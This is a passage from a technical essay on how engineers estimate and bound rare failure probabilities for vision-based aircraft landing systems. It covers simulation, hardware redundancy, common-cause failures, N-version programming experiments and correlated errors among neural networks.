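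Guided simulation can miss failures that depend on parameters the engineers left out, just as testing can miss failures in conditions absent from the test set. For example, an estimate that varies only glide slope and distance stays the same however badly the detector handles low sun. Both papers suggest adding such parameters, but a grid with 500 values for each of four parameters has 62.5 billion points. The time to fit the surrogate also grows with the cube of the number of images, so ten times as many images take about a thousand times as long.

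The method can also miss failures between tested points. Moss and colleagues assume a likelihood so concentrated that, half a nautical mile from the runway and close to a 3° glide slope, a patch 0.013° high and 25 metres long has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the detector failed only in that patch, it would use up Xwing's entire allowance. If 999 points were spread evenly, each would have to cover an area more than a hundred times as large. The method places more points in likely areas, but it still relies on the surrogate's assumption that neighbouring images give similar results. Networks sometimes make isolated errors that break this assumption. Durand said in his talk that Xwing was still working on robustness between samples.

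### Other ways to search for failures

Some methods look for failures without estimating how often they occur. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) connected a camera-based landing system to the X-Plane flight simulator and proposed using a search tool to find landings that violate the system's written requirements. One such landing reveals a flaw, at least in simulation, but finding many does not give a failure probability.

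*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the commercial planning software of a self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the program adds errors to the truck's measurement of its position.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
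| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing trains an agent by rewarding it for likely errors and penalising it when no collision follows. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences, samples new sequences from it and repeats. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and resulted from errors that were much more likely. Warner and colleagues attribute five of its nine collisions to the planner and classify the other four as physically unavoidable.

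The 94.6% measures how good the agent became at causing collisions and gives almost no information about how often trucks would crash. Only the 2,000 random runs support a bound on that rate, about 1.5 × 10⁻³ per cut-in, and it holds only for the assumed errors. Engineers could use the same method to test an autopilot that follows a runway detector, but they would need a realistic model of the detector's errors. Warner and colleagues score a sequence by adding the log-probabilities of its separate errors, which treats them as independent, but a network's errors often persist from image to image.

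Several newer methods estimate the failure probability itself. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate to choose where to sample and corrects for that choice with importance weights. When the weights apply to results from the original system, a poor surrogate mainly wastes runs, although the search can still miss a whole failure region. The cross-entropy method moves its sampling distribution step by step towards rarer failures. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), its estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions, as they did for Xwing's detector.

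Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a chain of more common events. Suppose that one approach in ten has a position error above 2 metres, that one in ten of those has an error above 4 metres, and so on. Six steps reach a probability of 10⁻⁶, and with 1,000 runs per step the estimate takes 6,000 runs instead of 100 million. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this idea with importance sampling and notes that surrogates can bias estimates of very small failure probabilities.

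The chain works only if large errors grow from smaller ones. A detector that mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway may jump from an error of 1 metre to one of 200 metres, and the approaches with errors of 2 or 4 metres would not show that this could happen.

### Simulated and real images

The results so far concern failures in the simulator, but some evidence suggests that simulated runway images resemble real ones closely enough to be useful for training. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained detectors on 1,000 real daytime images, 10,000 X-Plane images (half of them night scenes), or both. They tested the detectors on real images from eight other airports, 200 by day and 200 by night. The scores are average precision out of 100, on a stricter scale than the 0.967 from Bougacha and colleagues.

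| Training images | Real images by day | Real images by night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Training with simulated night images, and no real night images, nearly tripled the score on real ones. This is good evidence for training with a simulator. But using a simulator to estimate failure probabilities depends on whether a given detector fails equally often on simulated and real versions of the same approach, which Chigot and colleagues did not test.

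In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an approach simulator and compared 404 of its images with 469 real ones, some taken from YouTube videos. A pretrained network reduced each image to a list of numbers, and a second program used those numbers to place the images on a two-dimensional map. A simulated desert airport, for example, passed if it lay closer to real desert airports than to at least two of the three other kinds (coastal, mountainous and urban).

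In five reported repetitions, between 90.1% and 94.8% of the simulated images passed. Images of coastal airports from a middle distance did worst, with only 20 of 41 passing in four of the five repetitions. Zhu and colleagues say that their 90% criterion is not an aviation safety threshold and that simulated data cannot replace validation on real flights. Their test is also quite coarse, because an image can look like a desert airport and still have runway markings that are too sharp or too clean, and such details may determine whether a detector finds the runway threshold.

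Both Moss and colleagues and Durand and colleagues propose a more direct check, which is to fly some of the simulated points that are safe to fly and compare the detector's results. If the team draws real approaches at random from normal operation and recreates each one in the simulator, the comparison gives a limit:

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability of a success in simulation but a failure in reality

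If the detector has no cases of succeeding in simulation but failing in reality over 300 such pairs, the 95% upper bound on the last term is 1%. The bound on the real failure probability can't be smaller than that, even if the simulated failure probability is 10⁻⁹. To bring the last term down to 10⁻⁴, the team would need about 30,000 matched approaches without such a case. If the detector had no failures at all in those real flights, they would be enough to show that it met the target without any simulation.

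## How redundant hardware reaches very small failure probabilities

Engineers calculate failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour for redundant aircraft hardware; they don't test to that level either. They measure the failure rates of single components, around 10⁻⁵ per hour for avionics, and then work out how rarely several would fail together. The result depends almost entirely on the failures being independent.

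### Where component failure rates come from

Engineers can check a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour against ordinary airline records. If 1,000 aircraft with two flight computers each fly 3,000 hours a year, their computers run for a total of 6 million hours. At that rate, about 60 computers should fail each year, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 13%.

The FAA recommends estimating a component's failure rate from the service history of the same or similar components in a similar environment, counting failures from all causes. The rate should describe the middle of a component's life, after manufacturing defects have shown up and before wear sets in. Airlines replace parts with a limited life before their failure rate starts to rise. For a new part with no history, a manufacturer can run many units at once in a life test. If a thousand units run for 300 hours without a failure,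 the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the test is too short to measure wear.

### Two channels, or two out of three

For a constant failure rate λ, the probability p that a channel fails during a flight of t hours is

p = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and a one-hour flight, p is 10⁻⁵. If two channels fail independently, and either can do the job alone, the probability of losing the function is

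p² = 10⁻¹⁰

This meets the 10⁻⁹ target with a factor of ten to spare, but only if the aircraft can tell when a channel has failed. A computer that stops is easy to notice, while one that sends a wrong rudder command is not. Comparing two computers reveals that one of them is wrong but not which one. With three computers, the system can follow the two that agree. This two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two channels fail:

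3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

The factor of three appears because there are three possible pairs.

| Arrangement | What has to fail | Probability of losing the function in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | That channel | 10⁻⁵ |
| Two channels that shut down if they disagree | Either | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two channels that each detect their own failures | Both | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Three channels with a majority vote | Any two | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

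The comparing pair in the second row loses its function more often than a single channel, but it rarely sends a wrong command. Designers often install several such pairs, treating each as one unit.

Long flights leave less margin. On a ten-hour flight, p rises to 10⁻⁴, so the voting system's probability of failure is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. That is the highest figure the FAA would normally accept as "about" 10⁻⁹.

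These formulas greatly reduce the testing required. A pair of channels reaches a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a one-hour flight if each channel's probability is at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. About 95,000 failure-free hours on one channel would support the single-channel figure with 95% confidence, while testing the complete system would take three billion hours. The single-channel test is about 32,000 times shorter because the formulas assume that the channels fail independently.

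### Finding the failed channel

A backup helps only if the system detects the failure and switches to the backup. Suppose a second computer takes over whenever built-in tests find a fault in the first, and the tests miss 1% of faults. The system then loses the function with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the figure for two perfectly monitored channels.

Faults can also defeat a monitor in ways that engineers easily overlook. One FAA example is an intermittent short circuit in the path of the signal the monitor checks. If such a fault could cause a catastrophe by itself, the design violates the rule against single failures.

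After detecting a failure, the system has to isolate the failed channel so that it can't harm the others, for instance by drawing too much current or flooding a shared data line with messages. With only two channels left, the system can still detect a disagreement but can no longer outvote a faulty channel. If it has to shut down when they disagree, the probability of losing the system rises from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA therefore says that manufacturers may need to limit how long an aircraft flies with a known failure in equipment that affects the most serious failure conditions.

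### Backups that have already failed

A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens. An idle backup can break and stay broken for hundreds of flights, until someone checks it or the main channel fails. The probability that the backup has failed therefore depends on the time between checks instead of the length of a flight.

Suppose the main channel and the backup both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, flights last one hour, and mechanics check the backup every T hours. Averaged over the interval, the probability of losing both is about

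λ² · (T + 1) / 2

| Backup check interval | Chance that the backup has failed by the end of the interval | Average probability of losing both per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 hours | 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The same two channels meet the target if checked every ten hours but miss it by a factor of 50 if checked every 1,000 hours.

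The FAA asks manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, usually by adding monitoring. For those that remain, it prefers automatic checks, such as a test at power-up, to infrequent maintenance checks. A common limit is that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks should not exceed 1/1000. The FAA allows exceptions because frequent invasive maintenance creates a risk of mistakes.

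Two more limits apply when one latent failure and one further failure can together cause a catastrophe. For each active failure, the latent failures that could combine with it must have a total probability of no more than 1/1000. If a latent failure has already happened, the failures that could then cause the catastrophe must have a total probability of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

In one FAA example, an active failure with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour combines with a latent failure with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A flight lasts 2.5 hours, and mechanics check for the latent failure every 1,000 hours. The probability of both failures is therefore 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight. The design still does not comply, because the latent failure's probability of 4 × 10⁻³ exceeds the limit of 10⁻³. Checking every 250 hours would reduce it to the limit.

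### When channels fail from the same cause

A fire in an equipment bay can destroy two computers as easily as one. The beta-factor model is a simple way to include such common-cause failures. It assumes that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels at once, and that the rest are independent. The probability of losing both channels is then

((1 − β)p)² + βp

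With p = 10⁻⁵ and β = 1%, the first term is 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and the second is 10⁻⁷. The 1% of failures that are shared therefore contribute about a thousand times as much risk as the other 99%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two channels, one sufficient | Three channels, one sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
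| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Adding a third channel greatly reduces the probability of system failure when the channels fail fully independently, but it barely helps when 0.1% of failures are shared. Above that share, engineers gain more by removing shared causes of failure than by adding channels.

To meet the target with two channels, βp + p² must be no more than 10⁻⁹, so

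β ≤ (10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹⁰) / 10⁻⁵ = 9 × 10⁻⁵

At most one failure in about 11,000 may have a shared cause. The limit is slightly stricter in a two-out-of-three system, at about one in 14,000 (7 × 10⁻⁵), because independent failures account for 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the allowed failure probability.

Airline records can't confirm a share this small. Shared failures would have to occur less than 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, and supporting that with 95% confidence takes about 3.3 billion flight hours without a shared failure. The redundancy calculation avoids a test of billions of hours by assuming that shared failures are this rare, but testing that assumption would take just as long. The evidence for independence therefore has to come mainly from examining the design.

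### How engineers defend independence

Engineers look for things that channels share and remove as many as they can. The FAA lists typical shared causes of failure, including loss of cooling, leaking fluids, and mistakes in manufacturing or maintenance.

| Shared cause | Possible defence |
|---|---|
| Loss of electrical power | A separate supply for each channel |
| Fire, leaking fluid or flying debris | Computers in different places, with wiring on separate routes |
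| A faulty sensor that feeds several systems | Several sensors, on separate connections |
| A bad production batch or a hidden design flaw | Parts of different designs from different manufacturers |
| A maintenance mistake | Different mechanics, or work on different days |

Ageing can also make failures less independent. Two identical pumps installed on the same day, with similar workloads, may wear out at about the same time. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider this when they schedule maintenance, because the pumps' failure rate is no longer constant once wear begins.

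Three kinds of analysis help engineers find what they have missed:

- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft area by area. Engineers look at how equipment in the same area could interfere, including how installers might route or support the cables.
- Particular risk analysis starts from an outside event, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning, and follows everything it could damage at once.
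- Common mode analysis checks the combinations of failures that the safety calculation treats as independent. Engineers look for specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance errors that could cause all the failures in a combination.

These analyses give reasons to believe that specific shared causes are absent or acceptable, but they don't produce a value for β, and they can miss a cause that nobody thinks of. Even a small β would not be enough for catastrophic failures, because the FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure.

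### Three times three in the Boeing 777

In the Boeing 777's electronic flight controls, computers process the pilots' commands before the control surfaces move. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in all the hardware this depends on: the computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Tripling only the computers would have achieved little if all three had shared one power supply.

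Each of the three primary flight computers has three processing lanes, for a total of nine. Within each computer, one lane uses an AMD processor, one an Intel and one a Motorola. A flaw in one processor design could therefore disrupt three of the nine lanes, one in each computer, but the other six would not contain it. If all nine lanes were identical, the same flaw could disrupt them all at once.

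When a lane fails, the extra lanes also let an airline postpone some repairs until a convenient time. Yeh lists this deferred maintenance among the aircraft's new technologies.

Using different processors does not remove every shared cause of failure, though. All nine lanes implement the same requirements, so if those requirements are wrong for some unusual combination of conditions, every lane can meet them and still behave wrongly.

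### Three computers shut down in Taipei

On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines Airbus A330 with 87 people on board landed on a wet runway at Taipei's Songshan Airport with a light tailwind. A few seconds after touchdown, all three primary flight control computers shut down. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft), thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots pressed the brake pedals as hard as they could and stopped 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway. According to the Aviation Safety Network, nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

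AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021) reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings. Each flight control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and it shuts down if their rudder commands differ by more than a set threshold. The two channels are not perfectly synchronized. At touchdown, the computers switched from their rules for flight to their rules for the ground while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals. In the first computer, the channels were so far out of sync that their commands differed by more than the threshold.

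The first computer shut down and control passed to the second. Its channels were also well out of step, so it shut down too, followed by the third. The monitoring, which was supposed to isolate a faulty computer, had shut down three working ones. Engineers examined the first computer and found no hardware fault.

Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes the incident to the Byzantine Generals Problem, which Leslie Lamport described in 1982. In this problem, participants must agree even though some may give different information to different recipients. Comparing or voting on outputs can go wrong in a similar way if healthy channels start from different inputs or read the same input at different moments.

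The shutdown also showed that systems that seem separate can depend on the same computers. Spoilers, reversers and automatic brakes all help an aircraft stop. But the spoilers needed at least one working primary computer, the automatic brakes needed two, and the reversers needed an unlocking signal from the first or third computer. The shutdown therefore disabled all three systems at once. The manual brakes still worked, and the pilots could move all the main control surfaces through a simpler control mode.

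If the three computers had failed independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, all three would have failed in the same hour about once in 10¹⁵ hours. Airbus found no earlier case of all three failing at touchdown in the 44.3 million flight hours of its A330s and A340s with electrical rudder control. With 95% confidence, that record shows only that the rate of such triple failures was below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

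Adding more computers of the same kind would have been a poor remedy, because they would all have had the same weakness. A fourth might still have kept working if its two channels had happened to be closer in step. Identical copies protect very well against random failures but not against systematic ones.

Hardware design mistakes are systematic too. Some of Intel's early Pentium processors, sold in the 1990s, gave slightly wrong answers when dividing certain pairs of numbers. Three such processors in a voting system would have agreed on the wrong result. Complex electronic hardware therefore has to go through development assurance, as software does, and the 10⁻⁹ that engineers calculate from component failure rates does not include its design errors.

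## Why several learned models tend to fail together

Copies of a network make the same mistakes, so engineers can train a different second network instead of copying the first. The two will usually fail together less often than either one fails. But images that one network gets wrong tend to be ones that others get wrong too, so the probability that both fail can be far higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

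### Copies of one network

Suppose a runway detector reports a wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and its computer breaks down on one approach in 100,000. Adding a second, identical channel on the same camera lowers the probability of losing all computers from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of a wrong position stays at 10⁻³, so the total failure probability falls by only about 1%. A majority vote among three copies does no better, because agreement between copies shows only that the computers work. When the network is wrong, all three copies report the same wrong position and the voter accepts it.

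Small differences between the inputs can help keep redundant copies from failing together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on conventional software, describes two cases. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, which let them survive 82% of software-caused failures. In an experiment, Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs on which programs had failed and ran the programs again. The probability of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

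Two copies of a detector with separate cameras a metre apart would probably show a similar spread. An error that depends on a few pixels may affect only one of them, but snow on the runway affects both.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter accepts the majority's output. Its supporters hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they did.

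Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

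Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure probability was 7 × 10⁻⁴ per input. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. That difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Their published counts also show how much a second or third program would have helped on average:

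| Arrangement | Average failure probability per input | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two programs, both fail | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three programs, at least two fail | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two programs in a pair failed together 54 times less often than a single program failed, but 36 times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

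Pairs of versions differed widely in how often they failed together. Version 7 failed on only 71 inputs, but versions 12 and 14, written at the other university, each failed on all 71, so adding either to version 7 would have gained nothing. Version 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it never failed on the same input as version 7. Pairing it with version 7 would therefore have worked better than pairing version 12 with version 7, even though version 12 failed less than a twentieth as often as version 22.

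Some of the joint failures came from a shared misconception. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot about 180°. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

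Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

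Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left less room for diversity than their own short one. Most importantly, they argued that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because many of the joint failures in their experiment came from different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, that were triggered by the same input.

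Neural networks have no lines of code to compare, and two networks with completely different weights can still misread the same image.

The best evidence in the dispute is *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, for which a NASA-led team that included one of the critics again collected the same kind of data, this time from 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs again did not fail independently. A single program failed on 0.6% of inputs on average and a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.02%, so voting reduced failures by a factor of 30. Three equally reliable programs that failed independently would have lost the vote on about 0.01% of inputs, so the shortfall may have been smaller than in the first experiment.

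Both experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications. They claim that a calculation that assumes versions fail independently may be much too optimistic, not that multiple versions are useless. The reason the versions failed together is relevant to runway images, even though the particular bugs have little to do with them.

### Some inputs are harder than others

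*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that even perfectly separate development does not produce independent failures. For runway detectors, the argument starts with the many networks that a team could have trained by the same method from different random starting points. Let θ(x), the difficulty of image x, be the share of these networks that fail on it.

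If the team picks one network at random, its average failure probability is

E[θ] = Σ P(x) · θ(x)

where P(x) is again the probability of image x in operation. If the team picks two networks separately, both fail on image x with probability θ(x) · θ(x). Averaged over all images, the joint failure probability is

E[θ²] = Σ P(x) · θ(x)² = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product we would get if the models failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative, so the joint failure probability is at least the product. The two are equal only if all images that occur in operation are equally difficult.

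The two networks fail independently on any given image, but their failures are dependent when the image is not known in advance. If one network fails, the image is probably difficult, so the other network is more likely to fail too.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that each version fails on 10% of those, and that no version ever fails on the rest:

| Event | Probability with these difficult inputs | If failures were independent |
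|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Two versions both fail | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| At least two of three fail | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three versions all fail | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

When one version fails, the second fails with a probability of 10% instead of 0.1%. Majority voting among three versions reduces the probability of failure by a factor of less than four compared with a single version.

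Adding voters does not always help, because it makes failure more likely on images that most networks misread. If 60% of networks misread an image, a random network fails on it with a probability of 60%, a majority of three with 65%, and a majority of five with 68%. With a very large number of voters, the system fails on every image that more than half of the networks misread and succeeds on those that fewer than half misread. Suppose one approach in 10,000 shows something that most networks misread, such as a new taxiway that looks like a runway. These approaches alone keep the failure probability above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and adding voters raises their contribution towards 10⁻⁴.

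Littlewood and colleagues point out that the model can't predict the reliability of a particular pair of programs, because nobody writes enough versions of a program to measure θ. Networks are easier to produce in quantity. A team could train m detectors by the same method and count, for each test image, the number k that fail. The average of

k(k − 1) / m(m − 1)

over the test images estimates the joint failure probability of two such networks. The estimate for pairs of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment comes from the same formula. With 50 networks, a team would soon see whether the failures cluster on a few images. The estimate covers only that training method and the kinds of image in the test set, so it can still miss a rare condition in which all the networks fail.

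### Models that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every version comes from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if developers deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that version A and version B both fail becomes

E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the images that are difficult for one method are easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends this result to redundant hardware whose failure probability varies with its environment.

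Suppose network A fails on 10% of approaches in low sun and never otherwise, and network B fails on 10% of approaches to wet runways. Each condition occurs on 1% of approaches, and the two never occur together. How often both networks fail depends on how often B fails in low sun. For the table, suppose also that the two networks' failures in low sun are independent.

| B's failure probability in low sun | Both fail | Product of the separate probabilities |
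|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

A and B fail independently only if B fails as rarely in low sun as it does on average, on about one approach in 1,000. Even if B fails in low sun only a tenth as often as A does, the probability that both fail is nine times the product of their separate failure probabilities. Two cameras with networks trained on different data would probably still both fail more often in glare than in clear daylight.

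Negative covariance has occurred in practice, but only in what Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case, where researchers had planted errors in programs. They see no way to justify assuming it in advance for a real application. They do conclude that two equally reliable methods with different weaknesses should, on average, make a better pair than one method used twice, even if the covariance is positive. This advantage can disappear if the second method is much less reliable.

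The result also applies to systems in which one working version is enough. Majority voting can behave differently. Suppose low sun, snow and heavy rain each make up 0.1% of approaches. Network A always fails in low sun and snow, B in snow and rain, and C in rain and low sun. Each network fails on 0.2% of approaches. In each of the three conditions two networks fail, so the majority vote fails on 0.3% of approaches, compared with 0.2% for three copies of one network. A system that always picked the working network would never fail, but the aircraft would need another way to tell which network was working.

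Models built with different methods can still share a source of error. Networks usually share labels, much as programmers in an N-version project share a specification. A systematic labelling mistake therefore affects every network trained on those labels, whatever its architecture. Using separate annotation teams would reduce this risk, but the teams could still make the same mistakes because they would work from similar instructions.

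Keeping teams apart can also make wrong requirements harder to catch. Airbus used deliberately different software in the A320's flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing's reason was that it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch such errors. Similarly, two separate vision teams would be less likely to tell each other about an error in the runway database.

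### How strongly learned models' errors correlate

Engineers can make networks differ by varying their starting weights, architecture, training data or sensors. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends several of these methods and says that groups of networks, known as ensembles, gain reliability because their members make independent errors. Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests that this claim is too strong. Ensembles often make fewer mistakes than single networks, but they can do so even when their members' errors are not independent.

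*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) tested computer vision networks for correlated errors and concluded that independence between their errors "cannot be taken simply for granted", even when the networks use different sources of data. The results were preliminary and did not directly cover sensors as different as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

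For two networks that each fail with probability p, the correlation φ between their failures gives the joint failure probability:

joint failure probability = p² + φ · p(1 − p)

| Correlation φ | Both fail, if each fails with probability 10⁻³ | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | the same |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 101 times |
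| 0.3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 301 times |

A correlation of 0.01 accounts for over 90% of the joint failures here, although it would be negligible for most purposes. For rare failures, the correlation φ has nearly the same effect as the share of common-cause failures in the beta-factor model for hardware.

The measured correlation between the failures of two object detectors depends on what counts as a failure, since one may miss a runway that the other finds but locates inaccurately. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two metrics for systems that combine several detectors. For two runway detectors, the simplest solution is to set a limit on the position error and count how often both exceed it on the same approach.

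Recent figures come from a different kind of learned model, the language models that write software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that AI has made extra versions of a program much cheaper, and researchers are again studying whether combining versions improves reliability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises several of their results. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs written by AI agents, which reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining different models made their failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts.

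If runway detectors behaved the same way, a majority vote among three networks that each fail with probability 10⁻³ would fail with probability more than 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the networks failed independently, that probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁶. Code and camera images are very different, so this is an illustration, not a forecast.

Even a good score on such a comparison can be misleading, because for an aircraft the failures that remain matter more than the share removed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. Applied to the averages from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the measure gives 95% for a majority vote of three programs, even though the vote failed 34 times as often as it would have if the programs had failed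 independently.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Eckhardt and Lee's model offers a possible explanation. Suppose that an early detector fails on 10% of difficult images, which make up 1% of the total, and on 1% of ordinary ones. Better training then removes all the failures on ordinary images:

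| | Early detectors | Improved detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One network fails | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Two networks both fail | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Correlation between failures | 0.007 | 0.10 |

A single network becomes 11 times as reliable, but a pair becomes only twice as reliable. If developers tend to fix the easy cases first, the correlation between failures measured on early prototypes will be lower than that of the finished networks. The team therefore has to measure it again after each round of training.

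### Why a test can't confirm independence

Butler and Finelli showed why a team that runs two networks side by side for a while and sees no joint failures still cannot multiply their failure probabilities if failures are very rare. Suppose that three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails at a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If joint failures actually occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times as often, the team would still have a 92% chance of seeing none in 100 years of continuous testing.

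The problem does not depend on how cleverly the versions are combined. For a majority vote among versions 1, 2 and 3, the failure probability is

P(1 and 2) + P(1 and 3) + P(2 and 3) − 2 · P(1, 2 and 3)

where each term is the probability that the named versions fail together. No pair can fail together more often than the whole system fails. If the system is to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must also fail together less than once in a billion hours. Proving that by testing takes as long as testing the complete system.

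A model that predicts joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure would avoid this. Butler and Finelli see little hope of validating one, because researchers can check its predictions only where joint failures are common enough to observe. So although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that versions were not independent, no feasible experiment can show that versions are independent enough to meet a target of 10⁻⁹.

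The same applies to much less demanding claims about runway detectors. Suppose that two detectors each fail on one approach in 10,000, and that both fail on one in a million. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one in 100 million. A test of 30,000 approaches has a 97% chance of containing no joint failure, so it would probably not reveal that assuming independence makes the estimated joint failure rate 100 times too low.

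### What would justify a number for diversity

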